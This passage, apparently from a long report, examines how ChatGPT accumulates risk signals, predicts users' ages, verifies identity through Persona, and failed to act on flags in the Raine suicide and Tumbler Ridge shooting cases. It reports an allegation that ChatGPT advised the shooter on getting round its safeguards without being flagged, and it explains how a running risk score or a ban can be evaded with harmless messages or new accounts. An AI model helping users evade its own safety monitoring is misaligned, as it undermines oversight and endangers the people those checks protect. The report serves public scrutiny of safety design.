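A small neural network that learned how to combine the measurements did far better at first, ranking 99.3% of pairs correctly and raising false alarms in under 1% of harmless conversations. Much of that came from memorising the test's wording. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased the templates, the network ranked 82.9% of pairs correctly and raised false alarms in 42.5% of harmless conversations. A version trained to ignore the type of tactic held steady at 91.9%, with false alarms at 17.5%, but it was still seriously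 weak on unfamiliar tactics. When Mishra and colleagues trained this version on four tactics and tested it on the fifth, it ranked an average of 64.7% of pairs correctly. On split-up requests the figure was only 25.9%, meaning it usually rated the harmless conversation as riskier.

Choosing the alarm level was as hard as computing the score. On 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, the original network scored the attack above the ordinary chat in 91.9% of pairs, but it caught only 20.7% of the attacks at the alarm level chosen on the artificial data. In another test, the steadier version flagged all of about 1,000 ordinary chats at an alarm level of 0.476 and none of them at 0.492. The paper also reports that the detection rate rose from 90% at the first level to 100% at the second. Raising the alarm level can't catch more of the same conversations, so at least one of those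 rates must be wrong or come from a different set.

Models that read the text had an advantage. Given whole transcripts, GPT-4o-mini perfectly separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones in the artificial data. On the human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard, a small moderation model, ranked 99.7% of pairs correctly, but Llama Guard 3, also a moderation model, ranked only 69.5% correctly. These results favour storing a note over a number, since a note preserves some of what the person wrote, although none of these models had to work from a summary, as a model reading a note would.

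The numerical approach has mostly addressed people trying to extract forbidden information rather than people in distress. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) is closer to safety summaries. It tracks the emotional course of a chatbot's replies with two numbers, one for whether they are moving in a harmful direction and one for how intense the risk already is. The second is necessary because a measure of change alone would miss a conversation that stays bleak for an hour without getting worse.

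### A worked example

A simpler formula shows how small signals add up. It is an illustration only and not OpenAI's method:

r(t) = 0.8 × r(t−1) + s(t)

Here s(t) is the risk score of the newest message and r(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Each time a message arrives, the total first shrinks to 80% of its value and then gains the new score. Suppose a user sends four worrying messages that score 0.3 each, and the alarm goes off at 0.7. No single message comes close to that level. The table shows the total after each one, in three situations:

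| Worrying message | No interruption | Reset after the second | Four harmless messages after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.732 (alarm) | 0.300 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.886 (alarm) | 0.540 | 0.682 |

Without interruption, the total passes 0.7 and sets off the alarm at the third message. If the user resets the record after the second message, the total starts again from zero. If they then carry on in the same way, the reset only delays the alarm until the fifth message. Four harmless messages that score zero, such as questions about recipes, have nearly the same effect as the reset.

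The same arithmetic can flag the wrong person. If every message from a crime writer scores 0.15, half as much as those in the table, the total passes 0.7 at the thirteenth message, even though that message is no more alarming than the earlier ones.

Adding up scores also assumes that each message contributes new evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that signs of psychological risk tended to appear together and to recur in neighbouring replies. The paper treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of harm and repeated detections as more informative. That supports keeping a total, but five detections in a row may all come from one topic, and counting them separately would then exaggerate the danger.

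A total also can't recover meaning that the individual scores missed. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored each exchange in a conversation separately, and they acknowledged that this does not show how earlier context changes the meaning of a later exchange. For example, the question about painkillers might score 0.1 on its own, and adding 0.1 to Monday's total doesn't reflect how much worse the question looks after Monday's message. A model with a note about that message can connect the two.

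### How a signal fades

In the worked example, the total shrinks with each harmless message. After the alarm at the third message, one harmless message brings it down to 0.586, below the alarm level. It halves roughly every three messages, and after ten harmless messages it is 0.079. Someone who has calmed down is therefore soon treated like anyone else, but so is someone who asks ten questions about recipes and then comes back in the same state as before.

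The rate of fading therefore matters as much as the alarm level. If the total kept only 50% of its value each time, messages scoring 0.3 could never push it past 0.6 or set off the alarm, however many the user sent. If it kept 100%, it would never fall, and almost anyone who used the chatbot for long enough would set off the alarm.

It also matters whether the total fades with messages or with time. In the formula above it fades with messages, so a heavy user could clear it in an afternoon, while for someone who writes once a month it would last most of a year. Mishra and colleagues recommend fading old information with time in long conversations, but warn that a system with a short memory can miss a detail that comes up at turn 5 and again at turn 45. For users who stay just below the alarm threshold, they suggest treating repeated near misses as a risk and requiring a sustained calm period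 before the system returns to normal.

Ordinary chatbot memory can lose a warning sign much faster, because its designers want to keep useful facts. *DMF* (2026), a proposed memory system for AI assistants, scores each message on how well it should survive. In the paper's examples, a technical fact gets 0.86, an average message 0.44, an empty message 0.18, and an emotional remark that strays from the topic 0.08. If someone interrupted a programming question to write that they couldn't go on, this system might discard that message first.

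A safety summary avoids that problem because its only purpose is to keep the warning. OpenAI describes these summaries as expiring, and its experts advised on how long ChatGPT should consider earlier context, but the company has not said whether an older summary counts for less than a new one. If it doesn't, a summary on its last day could make ChatGPT as cautious as one written an hour ago, then have no effect the next day.

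## How does ChatGPT decide that an account belongs to a minor?

ChatGPT uses a model to estimate, from how someone uses their account, whether they are under 18. The estimate can override the birth date the person gave at sign-up. If the model classifies the person as a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, which filters more content and limits some features. Safety summaries expire, but OpenAI gives no expiry date for an age estimate. The estimate can change at any time until the user proves their age with a selfie or an identity document.

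OpenAI has published no error rates for this system. According to press reports, the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. In the most detailed outside test, people posing as young teenagers used adult accounts for a week, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they said they were 13.

### From the first plan to the current system

OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers but wants to "treat our adult users like adults". For example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. To apply both rules, ChatGPT has to distinguish adults from teenagers. OpenAI acknowledged in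 *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to do this.

The rollout on consumer plans began in January 2026 and was due to reach the EU within weeks. In August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It is ordinary ChatGPT with extra settings, instructions and filters, and has no separate app or model.

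OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the rollout, and the current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, together name five signals. OpenAI doesn't explain how any of them points to a minor, so the examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Signal | What might suggest a minor | Which adult might look similar |
|---|---|---|
| General topics of conversation | Homework, puberty, a first driving test | A teacher or a parent |
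| Times of day | Busy after school, quiet during lessons | Someone who works school hours |
| Usage patterns over time | Heavy use in term time, little in the holidays | A university student |
| Age of the account | A recently opened account | Any adult who is new to ChatGPT |
| Stated age | A birth date that makes the user just 18 | Someone who really is 18 |

ChatGPT considers the general topics people write about, as well as their behaviour and account details. Only the help page mentions topics, so the January announcement gave the impression that the system relied on the other two alone.

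OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal gets, how much history the model needs, or what confidence threshold it must reach before an account is treated as a minor's. It also has not said whether deleted or temporary chats contribute to the estimate. If they do, the estimate could outlast those chats, as a classification score can.

### When the estimate is uncertain or changes

In 2025 and again in January 2026, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version when it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. It doesn't seem to apply this default to new accounts, even though they have no history to analyse. Outside testers opened accounts with a stated age of 19 and got the adult version. The current help page doesn't mention the default and describes moving an account when a new prediction suggests that the user may be under 18. OpenAI may therefore trust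 the stated age until enough evidence contradicts it, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one it promised.

A new prediction can move an adult's account into ChatGPT for Teens even after months of normal use. The account stays open, and OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting the user to verify their age. An account can also move out of ChatGPT for Teens if the system later predicts that the user is an adult, or if a verified birth date shows that they have turned 18.

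ChatGPT assigns the age category to the account, not the device. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that, according to OpenAI, a parent and a teenager with separate accounts on one computer can each get the right version. If an adult and a teenager share an account, as the teenager and the nurse do in the earlier example, one of them will get the wrong version.

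### What changes for the user

ChatGPT for Teens reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. Teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. They may also get suggestions to take a break and homework reminders that steer them towards step-by-step tutoring, and they may see no advertisements.

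These limits could be a nuisance for an adult wrongly classified as a minor. A crime writer might lose help with a violent scene, and someone writing a novel about suicide might lose help with the whole book. The mistake doesn't automatically put the adult under a parent's supervision, because parental controls work only when a parent has linked their account. Even then, the parent can't read the conversations.

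Nobody has published a good measure of how much safer this version is for teenagers than the adult one. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compared replies to teenage accounts before and after the August launch, using 201 prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The underlying model may also have changed between the two tests. Both sets of accounts belonged to declared teenagers, so the comparison doesn't show how much protection a minor loses when the system mistakes them for an adult.

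### How to see and contest the category

Users can see whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18 or as an adult in Settings > Account > Age. OpenAI doesn't provide the underlying score or the reasons for it, and users can't edit their birth date there. Users get even less information about safety summaries.

An adult can contest the category by selecting "Verify age" and going through a check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document, or both, as in Italy. Users can cover the numbers on a document but must leave their full name, birth date and photo visible.

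In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to the help page, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can now verify at any time, and everyone else has to check whether their account offers the option. An adult who has been in the teen version from the start might therefore have no way to verify through Persona. A fault in the mobile apps has shown the verification button to people who aren't eligible.

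OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. Someone who dislikes having their habits analysed for signs of youth can therefore verify, if the option is available, even if their account is already in the correct age group. They must give a selfie or an identity document to another company, Persona. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or document and that Persona deletes them within seven days. OpenAI does receive and store a birth date or an age prediction.

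The selfie check also relies on an estimate, because Persona judges age from a face without a document. A young-looking 20-year-old could therefore fail both the behavioural test and the selfie. The document check is more reliable, but it reveals a person's name and exact birth date just to show that they are over 18. People who want neither check can email OpenAI to object to age prediction, though whether they have a right to stop it depends on data-protection law.

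### How often the system misses minors

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system was at one point classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its algorithm met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The errors mattered especially because OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic conversations, which it postponed indefinitely in March 2026.

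The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. If the system missed 12% of them, that would be 12 million people. Fewer should end up in the adult version, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version whatever the model predicts. But the system matters most for those who lie about their age, and the 12% figure may not apply to them. The figure also comes without a date, a description of the test, or the share of adults misclassified as minors.

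Common Sense Media tested the system by opening several accounts with a stated age of 19 and posing as young teenagers for seven days. Its testers sent 982 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours, about topics like middle-school homework, locker combinations, summer camp and needing a parent to drive them. Eventually they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account into the teen version or asked for proof of age.

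According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, ChatGPT saved a user's age to its memory. User-controlled memory could therefore show that a user was 13 while the separate safety system treated the same user as an adult. The separation seems to have kept useful information out of the safety system.

The test result is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure. If each account independently had a 12% chance of escaping detection, the chance of all three escaping would be about 0.2%. The accounts weren't truly independent, because the same organisation ran them in a similar way, and a week may be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time. Adults posing as children may also use the chatbot differently from real children. The most likely explanation is that the system does much worse on new accounts than on those used to calculate the 12% figure,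 so a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up could spend at least the first week in the adult version.

OpenAI said the testing did not accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work. Its specific objection was that much of the testing might have finished before parental controls became active on newly linked accounts. That could explain some missing alerts to parents, but not the age-prediction result, since those accounts claimed to belong to adults. Common Sense Media's institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, so any financial pressure would presumably have favoured a more favourable verdict for OpenAI.

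Some teenagers may avoid detection by using ChatGPT without logging in, which leaves no account history to analyse. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects these users and those who give a false age. OpenAI has not published an answer to either question.

### How often it mistakes adults for minors

There is no published rate for how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in teen mode during the rollout and that they saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. Complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because people who were classified correctly have little reason to post about it.

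Research on text gives a better idea of how hard it is to identify minors. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers whether someone is a minor from a conversation alone. A language model collects quotations that suggest the speaker's stage of life, checks that they describe the speaker now and not a child or a memory of school, and weighs signs of youth against signs of adulthood. It can also compare the conversation with up to three similar examples.

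The team tested it on 1,665 artificial Chinese conversations, half of them by minors, in which nobody stated their age. The adults were deliberately hard to tell apart from teenagers, since many were students or were preparing for exams. The published rates, averaged over three runs, work out to roughly these numbers:

| Method | Minors missed (of 833) | Adults wrongly flagged (of 832) |
|---|---|---|
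| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite directly | 98 | 149 |
| Full system | 80 | 52 |
| Full system without similar examples and other context | 64 | 118 |

The full system missed fewer minors and wrongly flagged fewer adults than the direct question did, so better design can reduce both kinds of error. But without the supporting context, the system caught about 16 more minors and wrongly flagged about 66 more adults. OpenAI faces a similar tradeoff when it decides how much confidence to require before moving an account. It could reduce its 12% miss rate fairly easily by accepting more mistakes about adults, so either error rate means little without the other.

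These results don't predict ChatGPT's accuracy, because the conversations were artificial and ChatGPT can also use behaviour over months. Half of the speakers were minors, and in a population with a smaller share of minors, a larger share of the flags would be on adults' accounts. People also find the task hard. On 40 conversations chosen mostly for their difficulty, 50 adult readers were right 72.6% of the time on average, and on the five borderline cases they did little better than guessing.

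Zhang and colleagues had their system treat the speaker as an adult when the evidence was insufficient, whereas OpenAI promised to treat such users as minors. Their system estimated age only when the situation justified it, because they considered unnecessary profiling a harm in itself. OpenAI describes no such restriction for ChatGPT, apart from the exemption for verified users. Zhang and colleagues recommended against basing high-stakes automatic decisions on an age estimate alone, and wanted human review and an appeal to be available in uncertain cases.

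OpenAI does not list voice among its signals, and listening to a voice may not solve the problem either. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to three language models that accept audio. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model that gave ages estimated that some children aged 5 to 11 were over 18. During the research, the maker of one model replaced it with a version that refused nearly every question about age. A company that had built its age check on that model could have suddenly lost the check, so Stewart and colleagues argue for testing the whole system instead of the model alone.

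### What researchers found at Persona

In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible on a server authorised for US government use. *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc.re), one researcher's own account, describes 53 megabytes of source code. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the code covered 269 kinds of check. Some compared faces with watchlists, and others searched for a person's name in news about subjects such as terrorism. The software could also give people risk scores.

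Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the files were a readable version of code already sent to every user's device and that the company didn't consider the exposure a major vulnerability. He also said the 269 checks are options and a customer doesn't necessarily need them all. In Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona also said the files came from an isolated test environment and exposed no personal data.

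None of the reports identifies a leaked selfie or document, so they don't contradict Persona on the main point. They also don't show that anyone who verifies a ChatGPT account is checked against a watchlist. But the code shows that Persona's software can do much more than confirm an age, while OpenAI's help page mentions only checking the birth date and whether the selfie matches the document. A published list of the checks OpenAI has switched on would settle whether it uses any others.

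Discord, a chat platform, ended a trial of Persona after less than a month, though both companies said they had parted before the files came to light. OpenAI was still a Persona customer when Gioino's article appeared. Discord had a more serious incident in 2025, when hackers reached the identity documents of more than 70,000 users through a different contractor, 5CA. Persona was not involved, but the breach shows why the seven-day deletion limit matters. Hackers can't steal a document from a company that has already deleted it, although they could still copy it if they broke in during those seven days.

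### Laws on age, and what other companies do

Few laws in force in 2026 require a general chatbot to check every user's age. Most apply to certain content or to younger children:

- **United Kingdom:** The Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks.
- **Australia:** Industry codes that took effect for AI chatbots in March 2026 require age checks on companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material.
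- **Italy:** A 2025 law on AI requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses an AI system.
- **California:** SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to software.
- **United States:** The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13.

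Under the Californian and US federal laws, a company's duties depend partly on what it knows. Estimating users' ages may therefore give a company new duties and make it harder to claim ignorance. ChatGPT's two age categories don't help much with the youngest users, because a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old fall into the same one. Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI deals with the federal law only by stating that ChatGPT is not intended for children under 13. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would go much further by banning minors from companion chatbots and requiring age verification.

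Google already infers age from behaviour on YouTube, and Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes ChatGPT's system as essentially the same. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's version wrongly restricted "countless" adult accounts, but gives no rate. Meta has to enforce a minimum age of 16 on its social networks in Australia and blocked more than 750,000 accounts there, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

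Anthropic and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, have stricter rules than OpenAI. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18. It said in December 2025 that its classifiers flag people who mention being younger, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 and introduced its own model for estimating users' ages, alongside age checks by Persona. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can therefore lose more on these services than on ChatGPT, where they keep their account and most of its features.

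### Objections from child-safety and privacy groups

Child-safety groups mainly object that the system is too slow and too easy to fool. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) wrote on behalf of Common Sense Media's institute that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving them access. The institute wants ChatGPT limited to adults until its protections work. Enforcing that limit would still require accurate age estimates or documents.

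Privacy advocates worry that such checks will become normal. Proton, which sells a rival assistant, warns that people of any age may have to reveal more about their identity and behaviour to use a chatbot. The Rage, a news site critical of age-verification laws, objects that Persona's exposed code compares selfies with watchlist photographs. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes a concern, shared by both camps, that a teenager who passes as an adult leaves teen mode entirely. Verification also ends age prediction, so a teenager who passed with an older sibling's help would no longer face the check most likely to detect the mistake.

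Altman defended identity checks in advance, calling them a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff". His defence would be stronger if OpenAI published how often the system mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, since nobody outside the company can tell how many teenagers the system protects for each adult it sends to Persona.

Fully meeting one group's demands would make things worse for the other, but the test with the 13-year-old personas suggests a change that might partly satisfy both. When a user repeatedly states an age under 18, OpenAI could immediately apply the teen protections and offer verification. This would catch some of the clearest cases without asking every adult for a document. It would also misclassify some novelists writing in a child's voice and parents quoting their children, so OpenAI would still need to offer everyone a quick appeal.

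## Do flags and bans prevent harm?

A flag prevents harm only if it leads to an effective response, and in the two best-documented cases it didn't. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm in the months before his suicide. OpenAI says it banned an account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, eight months before she killed eight people in British Columbia.

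Both cases became public because the protection failed, so they can't show how often flags work. Evidence of success is scarce and hard to collect, because the outcome looks the same whether a warning prevented an attack or nobody was going to carry one out.

### The scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit, alleges that a classifier scored every message and image Adam sent, in real time, for categories including self-harm and violence.

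The Raines allege that the system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 of those with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

According to the family, the scores triggered no action. OpenAI could stop a conversation, steer the user to help or send messages to human reviewers, and it already blocked requests for song lyrics and film scripts automatically. The Raines allege that OpenAI chose not to use these tools for suicide and self-harm, and that it never cut off a conversation with Adam. If that is right, a threshold of 90% instead of 50% would have made no difference, because no action was tied to the score.

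On his last night, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of a noose, which scored 0% for self-harm. The Raines attribute that score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. They don't make clear whether the score dates from that night or from a later test by their lawyers. ChatGPT's replies, as the family quotes them, indicate that the chatbot identified what the picture was for. So the classifier may have missed a danger that the chatbot detected from the rest of the conversation.

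The family's figures also show why the method of adding up scores matters. By their count, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so 20 flags a week would be about one in every hundred chats. A running total that shrinks by a fifth with each message, as in the earlier worked example, would have faded to almost nothing between evenly spaced flags, while a simple weekly count would have risen steeply. The Raines allege that OpenAI used neither method and had instructed the model to assume good intentions afresh each time.

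They also cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the filing, he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and pointed to terms of use that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The family's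 lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

If the figure of 100 is right, it weakens the claim that OpenAI never steered Adam towards help. It also supports the family's argument about detection, since ChatGPT must have detected the danger repeatedly. The two sides disagree mainly about whether repeating the same advice was adequate and whether a different response would have saved him.

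OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that people he had reached out to, including ones he trusted, ignored him. That is a distressed teenager's account, cited by the company his parents are suing. It is weak evidence of what his parents would have done if someone had told them about 23 messages scoring above 90%.

OpenAI says the family quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, but the family chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to a December update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

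The case has moved slowly since then, so the figures of 377, 181 and 23 remain allegations. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge took over. The Raines had opposed this. By late July there were about two dozen such suits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last years. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

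### From a ban to the killings in Tumbler Ridge

Much more of the Tumbler Ridge sequence is beyond dispute, because OpenAI set it out itself. On 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Put in order, her account and the later events are:

1. **Detection.** In June 2025 or shortly before, an automated system picked out a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar.
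2. **Human review.** Staff considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police.
3. **Ban.** OpenAI closed the account in June 2025.
4. **No referral.** The company did not see "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for contacting the police.
5. **Second account.** Van Rootselaar used another account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders did not catch.
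6. **Killings.** On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.
7. **Discovery.** OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The families' suits add allegations about the fourth step. Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT* (2026), a Greek report drawing on NPR, describes a suit filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived severe gunshot wounds. According to the suit, OpenAI's system had flagged the account for gun violence and planning, and the safety team advised management to tell the authorities. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that Maya's mother, Cia Edmonds, said 12 employees wanted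 to contact Canadian authorities.

O'Leary doesn't mention any internal disagreement. The rule was at fault if the reviewers applied the threshold and found that the account fell short, but a better rule might not have helped if they wanted to call the police and managers overruled them. The plaintiffs are seeking OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, which could show which of these happened.

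New messages about violence on the second account could have triggered a new flag even if OpenAI didn't know who owned it, but O'Leary doesn't mention one. The magazine Mother Jones has since published conversations from the months before the attack. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), they show ChatGPT giving Van Rootselaar advice about ammunition equipment and about getting round its safeguards without being flagged. If some of these chats took place on the second account, OpenAI's classifiers failed there as well.

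### When a provider calls the police

OpenAI's threshold in 2025 had two parts, and imminence was the harder one to meet. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who correctly believed in June that Van Rootselaar was dangerous might have had no sign that she would act soon. A rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people who are months away from violence, when the police or a doctor has the most time to help.

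O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. The company can now refer someone when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if they haven't discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

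Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats are easier to judge now that everyone knows what happened. A fairer test would mix them with other banned users' chats and give them all to reviewers who didn't know the outcomes. The number of harmless people the reviewers referred to police would matter as much as whether they picked out Van Rootselaar, because an unnecessary police visit can do harm.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, local helplines for users in distress, better detection of returning offenders and regular checks of the automated systems' thresholds. She did not promise to apply the new criteria to people OpenAI had already banned under the old ones, which is a serious gap because some of them may meet the new standard.

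The referral standard is OpenAI's own policy, and whether the law requires a warning is still in dispute. In Florida, survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and victims' relatives are suing the company. One suit says ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November 2026 it again asked the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

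The first of those arguments would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account. But if a company becomes liable once a person has read a flagged chat, it has an incentive to have people read fewer of them. A law that required providers to look for certain dangers, as well as report those they find, would remove that incentive, but it would also mean more monitoring of everyone else.

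### Lawsuits and investigations since the shooting

Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Seven families' lawsuits reached a federal court in California that month. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported 30 more in September, from students and staff. David Eby, British Columbia's premier at the time, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

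The province then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of negligence, of selling a defective product and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". "Could" is about as strong as the evidence allows, because for a call in June 2025 to prevent the shooting, the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have had to take it seriously, find the shooter and have legal grounds to act, and the effect would have had to last until February.

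Official inquiries have so far produced more disputes than findings. Canada's AI Safety Institute was reviewing OpenAI's safety protocols in April. British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June, after OpenAI failed to provide information about its practices and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. In September, the commissioner ordered the company to hand over the material, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology.

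The public may soon be able to judge the warning signs in Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released, with narrow redactions for passages such as advice on weapons. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation and privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

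### Where each chain broke

If the Raines are right, the system flagged the danger to their son hundreds of times, and the main failure was that nobody acted on it. In Tumbler Ridge, the threshold for calling the police failed first. The provider then failed to recognise the second account, which made the ban almost useless.

| Link | Raine (mostly the family's allegations) | Tumbler Ridge (mostly OpenAI's account) |
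|---|---|---|
| Detection | Worked on 377 messages, failed on the final image | Worked on the first account; no known flag on the second |
| Accumulation | Failed: flags rose to over 20 a week and nothing combined them | Failed across accounts: the first account's record did not follow her to the second |
| Threshold | Unknown whether any score would have triggered a response | Failed: the police referral required imminent planning |
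| Action | Failed: crisis resources, but no ended chat | A ban, but no call to the police |
| Identity linking | Not an issue | Failed until her name was public |

Better classifiers would have done little to prevent most of these failures. A more accurate score for the photograph might have mattered on Adam's last night, but only if a high score had triggered some action. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the classifier worked as intended and sent the first account to a human reviewer.

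A safety summary can help when warning signs build up within one account. It might have made ChatGPT more careful with Adam, but it wouldn't have carried over to Van Rootselaar's new account unless OpenAI had first worked out that both accounts were hers.

### Recognising a banned person's new account

O'Leary confirms that OpenAI has a system for identifying repeat offenders but doesn't describe how it works, perhaps because a description would help people evade it. Online services in general can compare a new account with banned ones in several ways:

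| What the service compares | How a banned person can avoid a match | What the service has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Open a new one | The old address |
| Phone number | Use a second SIM card or a relative's phone | The number, or a coded version of it |
| Payment card | Use the free version | A card identifier |
| Device or browser | Switch device or clear the browser's data | Technical details of the device |
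| Internet address | Switch from home broadband to mobile data | A log of past connections |
| Topics and writing style | Write about something else | Old chats, or a profile derived from them |
| Face or identity document | Borrow someone else's identity | A record of who the person is |

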